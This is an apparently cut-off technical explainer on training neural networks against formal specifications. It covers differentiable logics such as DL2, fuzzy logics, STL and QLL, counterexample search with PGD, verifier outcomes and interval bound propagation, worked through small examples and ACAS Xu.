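# Training neural networks with losses derived from formal specifications

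## What a specification, a loss and a verifier are

Property-driven training trains a neural network to satisfy a specification, which is a logical statement about its behaviour such as "for every input in this region the output stays below 1". A translation turns the specification into a number that measures how badly the network violates it, and training lowers this number just as ordinary training lowers the error on examples. Engineers use the method when examples don't sufficiently determine how the network should behave. An aircraft controller, for instance, should not give certain commands in certain situations, and an image classifier can change its answer when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that such specifications cover inputs that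 no data set contains, and conclude that a network cannot learn them from data alone. A network may happen to satisfy one, but ordinary training does not make it do so.

### A network and its data loss

A network is a function with adjustable coefficients, called weights. It takes a list of numbers x (pixel values, sensor readings) and returns another list f(x), often one score for each possible answer. It computes f(x) through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice in this field, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Changing the weights changes the function the network computes, and training is the search for weights that make this function useful.

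One weight and no ReLU is enough to do the arithmetic by hand: f(x) = w·x. Take three data points, each an input with its target value: (0, 0), (0.5, 1) and (1, 2). They come from sample code in Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training*, a tutorial chapter for the specification language Vehicle, which trains a slightly larger network on them. A data loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the targets. For numerical targets the usual choice is the mean squared error, which here comes to

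data loss = ⅓ · [(0 − 0)² + (0.5w − 1)² + (w − 2)²] = (1.25/3) · (w − 2)²

because 0.5w − 1 is half of w − 2, so its square is a quarter of (w − 2)². The loss is zero at w = 2, where the line f(x) = 2x passes through all three points, and it rises on either side. Classifiers mostly use another formula, cross-entropy, which grows as the probability that the network gives to the correct label shrinks.

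Gradient descent lowers a loss in small steps. Each step computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight slightly downhill. In the example the slope is (2.5/3)(w − 2), so at w = 0 it is about −1.67 and the next step makes w larger. The method uses only this slope, so a weight doesn't move where its slope is zero.

### The form of a specification

Most specifications in this field have the form "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". P defines which inputs the rule covers, and Q is the condition their outputs must satisfy. For the one-weight network f(x) = w·x, let P be "x lies between 0 and 1" and Q be "f(x) ≤ 1". If w is positive, the largest output on this region is w, at x = 1. If w is zero or negative, no output on the region exceeds 0. The specification therefore holds exactly when w ≤ 1.

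The data loss, however, is smallest at w = 2. A bigger network could not both fit the data exactly and meet the specification, because the third data point pairs the input 1 with the output 2, and the specification permits an output of at most 1 there. At w = 1, the largest weight the specification allows, the data loss is 1.25/3, or about 0.42.

The standard realistic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its lookup table of decisions took up more than 2 gigabytes, so its developers explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives ten specifications for a prototype of these networks. Each network takes five measurements of the encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, and returns a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left,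 weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best advisory. Two other quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks runs.

Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. In that situation "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which is to say that it must never count as the worst thing to do. P is then a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input:

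| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (feet) | 55,947.691 | 60,760 |
| Angle to the intruder (radians) | −3.141592 | 3.141592 |
| Heading of the intruder (radians) | −3.141592 | 3.141592 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 1,145 | 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 | 60 |

Property 2 itself fixes only three of these limits: the minimum distance, the minimum own speed and the maximum intruder speed. The others are the ordinary range of the inputs, as Katz and colleagues give it in their property 7. Q is a disjunction, a statement whose parts "or" joins together. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write it out, with y for the scores:

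y(clear) < y(weak left) or y(clear) < y(weak right) or y(clear) < y(strong left) or y(clear) < y(strong right)

One true comparison is enough. Anyone who copies the box from that paper should check it against the original, because its vector of limits sets the intruder's minimum speed at 60 feet per second, which leaves out the slow intruders.

Property 2 also shows that a specification can be stricter than necessary. Katz and colleagues checked it on 36 networks and found violations in 35. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after an earlier turn command they may rank "clear of conflict" last even for a distant intruder. This behaviour was later judged acceptable.

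### What a verifier returns

A verifier takes a network, a specification and usually a time limit, and searches for a counterexample, which is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. For property 2, that is a point in the box at which the score for "clear of conflict" is at least as high as each of the other four. The verifier can prove that no counterexample exists, find one, or run out of time without doing either. The standard file format for specifications describes the counterexample rather than the rule, so papers often report a proof that the rule holds as "UNSAT", short for unsatisfiable, meaning that no input fits the description.

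*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how the field's annual contest scores these outcomes. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for a timeout, crash or "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to provide the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input.

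That rule works because a counterexample is easy to check. A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs, and Katz and colleagues showed that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case quickly. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so a naive search over a network with 300 of them, the size of an ACAS Xu network, could face 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical verifiers rule out most of these early. Even so, Reluplex ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks for property 1, which sets an upper limit on the "clear of conflict" score over the same input box. The result for those four is "unknown", which is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails.

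A reported proof can also be unreliable. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 contest, bases its "UNSAT" answer on sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes it as high-confidence but unsound. Most verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network computes with rounded ones. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found counterexamples in the rounded version of networks that a verifier had certified.

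The form of a verifier's answer makes it hard to use for training. In the one-weight example, the verifier returns "holds" for every w up to 1 and "violated" for every w above 1. If we plot these answers against w as 0 and 1, the graph is flat except for a jump at w = 1. At w = 2 the slope is zero, and moving to w = 1.99 doesn't change the answer, so gradient descent has no information about which way to move w.

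Training can use the size of the violation. The largest output in the region exceeds the limit by w − 1, and above w = 1 any small reduction in w lowers this excess by the same amount. A specification loss is a number of this kind, which depends on the specification and the network and which training can lower. Vehicle's tutorial illustrates the step with the rule f(0) > 2 and the difference f(0) − 2, but the sign is wrong. Lowering f(0) − 2 moves the output away from satisfying the rule, so training should lower 2 − f(0) instead. A training program will run without reporting an error on either version.

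### Local and global specifications

Property 2 and the one-weight specification are global, meaning that each covers one region of the input space that doesn't depend on any data. A local specification covers a small region around each data point, typically all inputs that differ from the point by at most ε in every coordinate. The best-known example is robustness, which requires every input x within ε of a data point x̂ to give an output within δ of f(x̂).

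Image classifiers need local specifications because nobody can write down the condition "x is a photograph of a shoe". These specifications cover small regions around known photographs instead. Flinkow and colleagues consider this reasonable for images, where every nearby point is also an image, but less so for text, where the region around an encoded sentence may contain no other valid sentence. For controllers, whose inputs are physical quantities such as speeds and distances, a global box is usually the natural choice. However, a box cannot express a condition that relates one input to another, such as "the height is greater than the horizontal position".

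A global specification is either true or false of a network, while a local one makes a separate statement about each data point. Local results are usually summarised as verified satisfaction, the share of points for which the verifier finds a proof. Suppose w = 1.5 in the small example, and apply the rule f(x) ≤ 1 only within 0.1 of each data point, staying inside [0, 1]. The largest outputs in the three regions are 0.15, 0.9 and 1.5, so two of the three statements hold and verified satisfaction is 67 per cent. The global specification is false because, for example, f(0.8) = 1.2. No local statement covers the input 0.8, which lies outside all three regions.

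The choice of ε also matters a great deal. In Vehicle's tutorial, a clothing-image classifier passed on 413 of 500 images at the smallest of four values of ε and on none at the largest.

### Continuous verification

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary code has to repair that code. *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning* (Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz, 2020) argues that when a neural network fails verification, one can instead verify a different network, because many sets of weights fit the data about equally well and it matters little which one is deployed. The paper proposes the name "continuous verification" for methods that use this freedom.

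The cycle starts with a written specification. Training produces a network, and the verifier checks it against the specification. A proof ends the cycle, at least until new data arrive. After a counterexample or a timeout, training resumes with a loss derived from the same specification, and the verifier runs again. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of one formula for both training and verification as the cycle's defining feature. Retraining is usually necessary. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) ran a verifier on accurate image classifiers with ordinary training. It proved robustness for between 0 and 1.5 per cent of the images, depending on the definition of robustness.

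In practice, people fail to use the same specification for training and verification. Adversarial training, the common way to make a classifier robust, finds the worst small change to each training input and trains on the result. Casadio and colleagues identify the property behind it as the one above, that the output moves by no more than δ. Verification papers usually use a different property, that the correct label keeps the highest score. A network can satisfy the first property and fail the second, either because a small change in the output is enough to change the label or because its answer is stable but wrong.

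"Continuous" can also describe the verification of networks that engineers keep updating. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) is about the conditions under which an old proof makes a complete new one unnecessary after an update.

### From rule penalties to specification languages

The idea of penalising a network for breaking rules is older than the tools that verify the result. The early methods that Flinkow and colleagues list in their 2026 paper include Logic Tensor Networks, from 2016, and semantic-based regularisation, from 2017, which adds logical rules to the training objective as extra loss terms. In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced semantic loss, one of the first methods to translate propositional logic into a loss. Propositional logic applies "and", "or" and "not" to true-or-false facts. In 2019, Fischer and colleagues extended the approach with DL2 (Deep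 Learning with Differentiable Logics) to a fragment of first-order logic, which has "for every" and can compare numbers. DL2 gave the family its name. A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns comparisons and connectives into arithmetic with usable slopes.

Verification developed over the same period, with Reluplex in 2017 and an annual competition from 2020, and it had its own file formats. An engineer who wanted to train a network to follow a rule, verify it and then use the result in a proof about the whole system had to write the rule three times, once for each tool, and judge informally whether the versions agreed. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes a language in which the user writes the specification once, in physical units. A compiler then translates it into a loss for training, queries for a verifier and a statement for a proof assistant (a program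 in which people write machine-checked proofs). The paper's example is a car that must stay on a road six units wide in a gusting crosswind. The specification bounds the steering correction for every pair of sensor readings within 3.25 units of the centre line, and is about a page of code that an engineer with no background in machine learning could check.

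## Turning a written specification into a loss

A differentiable logic translates a specification starting with its innermost parts. It turns each comparison into a number, uses "and" and "or" to combine these numbers into one, and turns "for every input" into a search for the input that gives the worst result. The logics in use treat comparisons in similar ways and differ mainly in how they handle "and" and "or". This choice determines which parts of a formula receive a gradient, the list of slopes that gradient descent follows.

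### DL2

In DL2 a loss of 0 means "true" and a positive loss measures the violation. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, start from one comparison:

t ≤ t′ becomes max(t − t′, 0)

For the rule f(x) ≤ 1 and the one-weight network f(x) = w·x at x = 1, this gives a loss of 1 when w = 2 and a loss of 0 when w = 0.9. Two more rules combine losses, with L(A) for the loss of a formula A:

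A and B becomes L(A) + L(B)

A or B becomes L(A) · L(B)

The loss for "and" is the sum of the two conditions' losses, and the loss for "or" is their product. Since no loss is negative, the sum is zero only when both conditions hold, while the product is zero when either holds. The overview table in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* swaps the two rules, so copying them from there gives an "and" whose loss is zero even when only one condition holds.

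"t = t′" means t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t, so its loss is |t − t′|. Fischer and colleagues use equality, for example, to specify that the output values of a galaxy image generator should have the same sum as its input values. The loss for "t ≠ t′" is a fixed amount ξ when the two sides are exactly equal and zero otherwise. "t < t′" means t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′. The slope of the ξ term is zero wherever the slope is defined, so in training "<" behaves like "≤".

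DL2 has no operation for "not". The loss is 0 whether a formula holds narrowly or by a wide margin, so it can't be used to calculate how far the negation is from being true. DL2 therefore rewrites the formula before translating it into a loss. It turns "not (A and B)" into "(not A) or (not B)" and "not (t ≤ t′)" into "t′ < t", and repeats such steps until no "not" remains. "A implies B" becomes "(not A) or B", which a network can also make true by making A false.

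Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires "clear of conflict" to score lower than at least one of the four turns, which DL2 translates into a product of four violations. Suppose the network scores "clear of conflict" at 0.9 and the turns at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. All four comparisons fail, by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the loss is 0.0024. The slope for each violation is the product of the other three, which is 0.006 for the violation of 0.4 and 0.024 for the violation of 0.1. Training therefore pushes hardest on the comparison closest to being true, which is sensible because only one has to hold. But the loss is about forty times smaller than the smallest violation, so a DL2 loss near zero on a disjunction is weak evidence that the violation is small.

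Fischer and colleagues' main theorem is that L(φ) = 0 exactly when the formula φ is true. The proof goes through the translation rules one by one. The theorem applies to given weights and a given input, so a loss of 0 at a thousand inputs proves the formula only at those inputs.

### Fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logics give each statement a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The loss is 1 minus the truth value. For two statements with truth values a and b, the three best-known versions are:

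| Logic | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b |

A fourth, Yager logic, has a parameter. It equals Łukasiewicz logic when the parameter is 1 and approaches Gödel logic as the parameter grows.

These logics were built for statements that already have a truth value, so they normally lack a rule for "t ≤ t′". Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, use

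t ≤ t′ becomes 1 − max(t − t′, 0) / (|t| + |t′|)

This formula measures the violation relative to the size of the numbers, so "21 ≤ 20" and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" are equally false. DL2 assigns them losses of 1 and 1,000. However, if t is positive and t′ is zero or negative, the fraction equals 1 whatever the two numbers are. The truth value is then stuck at 0 and the slope is zero, so a violated rule such as "the output is at most 0" produces no gradient. This problem doesn't arise when probabilities are compared with a positive threshold, but it can arise with a controller's raw scores, which can have either sign.

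### Signed measures: STL and QLL

Another family of logics drops the cut-off at zero and translates "t ≤ t′" as t − t′, which is positive when the comparison fails and negative when it holds with a margin.

One method comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about signals over time, such as "the robot reaches the door within ten seconds and always stays clear of the wall". STL's traditional measure of how well a signal meets such a statement scores conditions joined by "and" by taking the minimum of their scores. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, wanted to use this measure as a reward for a learning robot but found the minimum unhelpful, because improving any condition except the worst leaves it unchanged, a problem they call shadowing.

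Their replacement is easiest to read as a loss. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the signed violations of the conjuncts (the parts that "and" joins), let v_max be the largest, and let rᵢ = vᵢ/v_max − 1. If at least one conjunct fails, the loss of the conjunction is

v_max · Σ e^((1+ν)·rᵢ) / Σ e^(ν·rᵢ)

where ν is a positive constant that determines how strongly the worst conjunct dominates. If all conjuncts hold, the loss is minus a weighted average of their margins, with most weight on the smallest margin. If the worst conjunct lies exactly on the boundary, the loss is 0. That last case causes trouble in practice. Someone who writes "the correct label scores at least as high as every label" includes a comparison of the correct label with itself. Its value is always 0, so the loss can never fall below 0.

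Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), published in May 2026, uses smooth versions of the maximum and minimum instead. For two formulas with signed losses a and b,

A and B becomes (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

A or B becomes −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

"Not" reverses the sign. As p, the hardness, increases, "and" approaches max(a, b) and "or" approaches min(a, b). The derivative of "and" is e^(pa)/(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) with respect to a and e^(pb)/(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) with respect to b. Both derivatives are positive and they sum to 1, with the more violated conjunct getting the larger share of the gradient.

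Flinkow and colleagues chose these operations because machine learning already uses them in its ordinary losses, and for classifiers they reproduce one of those losses exactly. The specification in this case is that the correct label c scores at least as high as every label i. Each comparison has the value yᵢ − y_c, and at p = 1 the conjunction over all labels is log Σ e^(yᵢ − y_c), which is the cross-entropy loss. For this specification, training on the QLL loss at the worst nearby input is therefore the same as standard adversarial training.

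### Semantic loss

Xu and colleagues' semantic loss treats each output of the network as the independent probability that some yes-or-no fact is true. It adds up the probabilities of all combinations of facts that satisfy the formula and takes minus the logarithm of the total. Suppose a network is given a photograph of a die and outputs a probability of 0.8 that face 1 is visible and 0.3 that the opposite face, 6, is visible. The formula requires exactly one of them to be visible. The combination "1 but not 6" has probability 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.56 and "6 but not 1" has 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.48. The loss depends only on what the formula means, whereas in DL2 writing a condition twice doubles its loss. Fischer and colleagues point out that semantic loss cannot express conditions on numerical outputs, such as f(x) ≤ 1, and that it becomes intractable for large formulas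 with many variables.

### One formula in several logics

Suppose a network returns y₁ = 1.5 and y₂ = 1.2, and both should be at most 1. The violations are 0.5 and 0.2, and the fuzzy truth values are 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8 and 1 − 0.2/2.2 ≈ 0.909. The table gives the loss of "y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ 1", its slope with respect to each output, and the loss of the weaker formula "y₁ ≤ 1 or y₂ ≤ 1", which is also false here.

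| Logic | Loss of "and" | Slope for y₁ | Slope for y₂ | Loss of "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.700 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Gödel | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.291 | 0.320 | 0.413 | 0 |
| Product | 0.273 | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| STL, ν = 1 | 0.420 | 0.804 | 0.091 | 0.255 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 1.054 | 0.574 | 0.426 | −0.354 |
| QLL, p = 10 | 0.505 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.195 |

Under Gödel logic, the gradient with respect to y₂ is zero, so a training step corrects only y₁. Łukasiewicz logic assigns a loss of 0 to a disjunction whose parts are both false, and QLL at p = 1 assigns it a negative loss. The losses for the same conjunction also differ by a factor of five, so when the specification loss is added to a data loss, a weight that suits one logic will not suit another.

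### When a loss value can be trusted

A loss is sound if the formula is true whenever the loss value counts as "true", and complete if the value counts as "true" whenever the formula is true. The next table compares the logics on soundness and on two properties of their gradients. An "and" is shadow-lifting if, when its conjuncts all have equal values, improving any one of them improves the value of the whole conjunction.

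| Logic | Loss that counts as true | Sound | Shadow-lifting | Gradient once the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 | yes | yes | none |
| Gödel | 0 | yes | no | none |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | no | no | none |
| Product | 0 | yes | yes | none |
| STL | 0 or below | yes | yes | yes |
| QLL, finite p | 0 or below | no | yes | yes |
| QLL, p = ∞ | 0 or below | yes | no | yes |

In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) put the earlier logics into one common language. Most of these entries agree with theirs, except that they class STL as unsound. This depends on which number stands for "true". They tried +∞ (in STL's original orientation, where larger is better), which no ordinary comparison reaches. If the sign determines truth instead, as Varnai and Dimarogonas intended, the formula above is sound, because the loss is positive whenever the worst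 conjunct fails.

Fuzzy logics can also lack completeness. Ślusarz and colleagues give the example "not (5 ≤ 3)", which is true. The comparison 5 ≤ 3 has the truth value 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, so its negation gets only 0.25, and training would keep penalising a formula that already holds. DL2 avoids this by rewriting the formula as 3 < 5 before translating it.

Hand-written proofs in this area have contained mistakes. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the logics in the proof assistant Rocq and found errors in how earlier work had scaled fuzzy comparisons to the range from 0 to 1, as well as gaps in the original argument that STL is shadow-lifting.

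Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that a theorem like DL2's is of little use because in practice the loss is never exactly 0. This is right for equalities such as the galaxy rule but too strong for inequalities, since the one-weight network has a DL2 loss of exactly 0 at every weight up to 1. They are also right that the theorem gives no meaning to a loss of 0.01. Their own theorem equates e^(−loss) in QLL with a degree of satisfaction, but it covers only formulas without "for every". Because it replaces yes-or-no truth with a degree, an engineer can't use it to determine which loss is low enough for the original rule to hold.

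### Why no "and" has every good property

A logician would want "and" to be idempotent, so that "A and A" has the same value as A, and associative, so that brackets make no difference. Varnai and Dimarogonas argued that no "and" can have both properties and also be shadow-lifting. The argument is short if shadow-lifting means that the value of the conjunction rises strictly whenever either conjunct rises. Let m be the value of and(1, 2). Then

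and(1, m) = and(1, and(1, 2)) = and(and(1, 1), 2) = and(1, 2)

so replacing 2 by m changes nothing, and since "and" rises strictly, m must be 2. The same steps with a second 2 in place of the second 1 show that m must be 1, which is a contradiction.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan omit idempotence when they report the result, which would mean that no "and" can be both associative and shadow-lifting. But DL2's addition is both. Ślusarz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the original proof fails in their common language, and they left the question open. Their doubt concerns the weaker definition of shadow-lifting, which covers only points where all conjuncts are equal. The argument above does not depend on that definition.

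Each logic therefore lacks at least one desirable property. Gödel logic lacks shadow-lifting. DL2, product logic and QLL lack idempotence, so repeating a condition makes it count for more. STL lacks associativity, so grouping the same three conditions differently can change the loss.

Varnai and Dimarogonas also proved that no "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. If one conjunct is exactly on the boundary and the other holds, a sound and continuous measure must be 0, however well the other holds. Where both are on the boundary, the slope with respect to each conjunct is therefore zero. Idempotence requires the measure to rise by ε when both conjuncts rise by ε from that point, which a smooth function with zero slopes cannot do.

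The definition of shadow-lifting allows odd behaviour when the conjuncts have unequal values. In the worked example, the conjuncts failed by 0.5 and 0.2, and the STL loss was 0.420. If the second conjunct improves until it holds with a margin of 0.5, the loss rises to 0.448, even though one of the two conditions is now true. Flinkow and colleagues notice a milder form of this in their 2026 paper, where plots show STL gradients pointing in a somewhat different direction from those of the maximum. They suggest this as a reason why QLL did better than STL in their experiments.

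### Gradients that disappear

A zero slope does the most harm while the formula is still false. Fischer and colleagues give an example with two numbers between 0 and 1 that should both equal 1 but start at 0.2. A translation in the style of Łukasiewicz logic uses max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0), which stays at 0 under any small change, so gradient descent cannot start. The DL2 loss is |0.2 − 1| + |0.2 − 1| = 1.6, with a slope of −1 for each number. Product logic has a weaker version of the same problem. The slope for each conjunct is the truth value of the other, so both slopes are nearly zero when both conjuncts are nearly false.

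It is less clear whether the gradient should also remain nonzero once the formula is true. With DL2, training on the one-weight specification stops at w = 1, just inside the allowed range, and after that only the data loss affects w. A signed loss keeps decreasing as w falls to 0, where the network outputs 0 everywhere. But a specification that only just holds at the inputs the search has found may fail at a neighbouring input, and a margin protects against this.

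Flinkow and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the cut-off at zero. They trained image classifiers to keep the score of the correct label above a fixed threshold throughout a small region. This property has no "and" or "or", so STL and QLL give the same loss, and DL2 differs from them only in stopping at zero. A verifier proved the property far more often for the networks trained without the cut-off. Flinkow and colleagues offer two explanations, that the loss without the cut-off still has a gradient after the property is satisfied and that its range better matches that of the cross-entropy loss. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

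### How a soft connective can mislead

QLL's smooth "or" is always at or below the true minimum, and its smooth "and" is always at or above the true maximum. At p = 1, two disjuncts (parts joined by "or") that each fail by 0.1 give

−log(2 · e^(−0.1)) = 0.1 − 0.693 = −0.593

which counts as true. Two conjuncts that each hold with a margin of 0.1 give +0.593, which counts as false. At p = 10 the error shrinks to a tenth. The disjunction gives 0.1 − 0.069 = +0.031 and the conjunction −0.031, and both signs are correct.

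With n parts the error is at most (log n)/p. In the ACAS Xu example, where all four comparisons fail by between 0.1 and 0.4, QLL gives −1.143 at p = 1 and +0.056 at p = 10. A disjunction of n parts is guaranteed to hold at the given input only when its loss is at most −(log n)/p. For the soft "and", a loss of 0 or below guarantees that every conjunct holds, but this test can be too strict to be useful. The classifier rule above includes the comparison of the correct label with itself, which adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum, so its loss is positive at every finite p however good the network is.

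None of this stops gradient descent, which uses slopes and ignores the sign. It is a problem when a program uses the sign to decide that training is finished or that an attack has failed to find a violation. For those decisions, the program should evaluate the formula with the ordinary maximum and minimum, for which Flinkow and colleagues prove soundness. Raising p during training is an imperfect remedy because it can shrink the slopes. In the worked example, the slope for y₂ fell from 0.426 at p = 1 to 0.047 at p = 10, and for very large p the shadowing returns.

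### "For every input" as a search

All the rules so far give a number for a single input. A specification of the form "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))" is only as good as its worst case, so training has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over the weights: the maximum, over all x that satisfy P, of the loss of Q(f(x))

For a local specification, training minimises the average of this maximum over the data points, each with its own region. Fischer and colleagues describe the arrangement as a game between an adversary that looks for counterexamples and an optimiser that changes the weights. Their training procedure repeats three steps:

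1. Draw a small batch of examples from the training set.
2. For each example, keep the weights fixed and search the allowed region for an input z at which "not φ" has the lowest loss.
3. Keep each z fixed and change the weights by one gradient step that lowers the loss of φ at z.

The search in step 2 is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves z a short way along the gradient and, if z has left the region, moves it to the nearest point in the region. For a box, this projection replaces any coordinate above its upper limit with the upper limit and any coordinate below its lower limit with the lower limit. The region of radius ε around an image is also a box. Fischer and colleagues also apply PGD to other convex sets with a fast projection, such as line segments and round balls.

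In principle P could go into the loss like any other part of the formula. The search would then minimise a sum such as

max(0, distance from the data point − ε) + max(0, score of the correct label − δ)

where the first term keeps the input in the region and the second lowers the score until the rule fails. Fischer and colleagues explain why this works badly. The two terms have different magnitudes, and gradient methods tend to concentrate greedily on one of them. If the distance term loses, the search returns an input outside the region, which isn't a counterexample. With projection, every point the search visits satisfies P.

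The sides of a global box can differ so much in width that no single step length suits them all. In property 2, the distance to the intruder ranges over about 4,800 feet and the angle over about 6.3 radians, so a step long enough to search the distance would move the angle from one limit to the other. The step has to be proportional to the width of each side, or the inputs have to be rescaled first. A global box also has no data point at its centre, so the search needs other starting points, such as random ones.

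### What the search should maximise

The choice of logic affects the search as well as the weight update. Suppose the one-weight network has w = 2, the rule is f(x) ≤ 1 for x from 0 to 1, and the search starts at x = 0.2 and moves by 0.1 times the slope. The true worst case is x = 1, where the violation is 1.

- If the search maximises the DL2 loss of the rule, max(2x − 1, 0), the slope at 0.2 is zero and x never moves. The loss that reaches training is 0.
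- If it minimises the DL2 loss of the negated rule, max(1 − 2x, 0), it moves to 0.4 and then to 0.6. There the rule fails, the loss of the negation is 0, and the search stops with a violation of 0.2.
- If it maximises the signed value 2x − 1, it passes through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 1, where the projection holds it. The violation is 1.

In DL2, maximising the loss of a formula is not equivalent to minimising the loss of its negation, as the example shows, although Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan say it is. Fischer and colleagues' version, which minimises the loss of the negation, finds counterexamples from a safe starting point, but that loss does not favour the worst one.

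The position of "for every" in the formula also affects the loss. Suppose that at each point x from 0 to 1, one conjunct is violated by x and another by 1 − x. A single search over the DL2 sum finds a maximum of 1, because the violations always add up to 1. Separate searches for the two conjuncts find 1 each, or 2 in total. Logically, "for every x, A and B" means the same as "for every x, A, and for every x, B", but among the logics that Ślusarz and colleagues compared, only Gödel logic gives both versions the same value. A disjunction can't be split this way, because "for every x, A or B" is weaker than "for every x, A, or for every x, B". The search must therefore evaluate the whole disjunction at each point.

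### A weak search makes the loss too low

The loss at the input the search returns is at most the true maximum, so a poor search makes the specification loss too low. If the loss curve falls to zero, the network may have improved, or the search may have stopped finding violations.

Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 experiments show how much the result of an attack can depend on the logic used to build the search. They attacked each trained network twice, once with a search built from the logic used in training and once with a search built from QLL. One group of networks was trained with Gödel logic to recognise handwritten digits, under the rule that the correct label keeps the highest score. The Gödel search found no violation around 94.7 per cent of the test images, compared with 0.3 per cent for the QLL search. For networks trained with DL2 never to rank footwear above the correct label of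 a piece of clothing, or the reverse, the figures were 99.8 per cent with the DL2 search and 61.8 per cent with the QLL search. Since the networks were the same in both attacks, the difference comes entirely from the search. All these searches used AutoPGD, a variant of PGD chosen because the plain version depends heavily on well-tuned settings, so a better optimiser does not make up for a loss with poor gradients.

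Random sampling is even weaker. With w = 1.05, the one-weight network breaks its rule only for x above 0.952, and ten random points all miss that strip 61 per cent of the time. An image has hundreds of input values instead of one, and the points that violate a rule can fill a far smaller share of the region. Ślusarz and colleagues implemented their common language in Vehicle and used random sampling to evaluate "for every" in their experiments, leaving better search methods to later work. Anyone who compiles a loss with Vehicle should check which sampler it uses by default and supply a gradient-based search if it is random.

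More steps and starting points bring the result closer to the true maximum, but no number of them can prove that the search has reached it. A guarantee requires an upper bound on the maximum, which bound-based losses compute.

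## Computing the loss from a verifier's bounds

A bound-based loss replaces the search with a calculation. It starts from the lower and upper limits of the inputs and works out limits for every unit of the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the outputs. No input in the region can push an output past these limits. The loss is the violation at the worst outputs that the limits allow. For any network and any region,

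loss at the input a search finds ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

Certified training lowers the quantity on the right, often together with one of the others.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get such limits is interval bound propagation (IBP). Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe it for networks with ReLUs. A box of inputs with limits l and u has the centre c = (l + u)/2 and the half-width r = (u − l)/2 in each coordinate. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. It turns the box into a new one with

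new centre = W·c + b

new half-width = |W|·r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. A negative weight flips an interval but doesn't make it narrower. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it acts on the two limits separately:

new l = max(l, 0)

new u = max(u, 0)

The verifier computes the next linear layer's bounds from the centre and half-width of this box. Kaulen and colleagues' formula for the centre leaves out the bias b, so code copied from it gives wrong bounds whenever b isn't zero.

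Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, give a small example that can be followed by hand. A car's network receives the speed v at which an object approaches and the object's angle θ, and scores the actions "report" and "ignore". For v from 0 to 5 and θ from 0.5 to 2.5, "report" must score higher. The network computes

report = ReLU(v + 0.5θ) − ReLU(v − θ)

ignore = 0.5 · ReLU(v + 0.5θ) + ReLU(v − θ)

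and interval arithmetic gives these limits:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| v + 0.5θ | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| v − θ | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| ReLU(v + 0.5θ) | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| ReLU(v − θ) | 0 | 4.5 |
| report | −4.25 | 6.25 |
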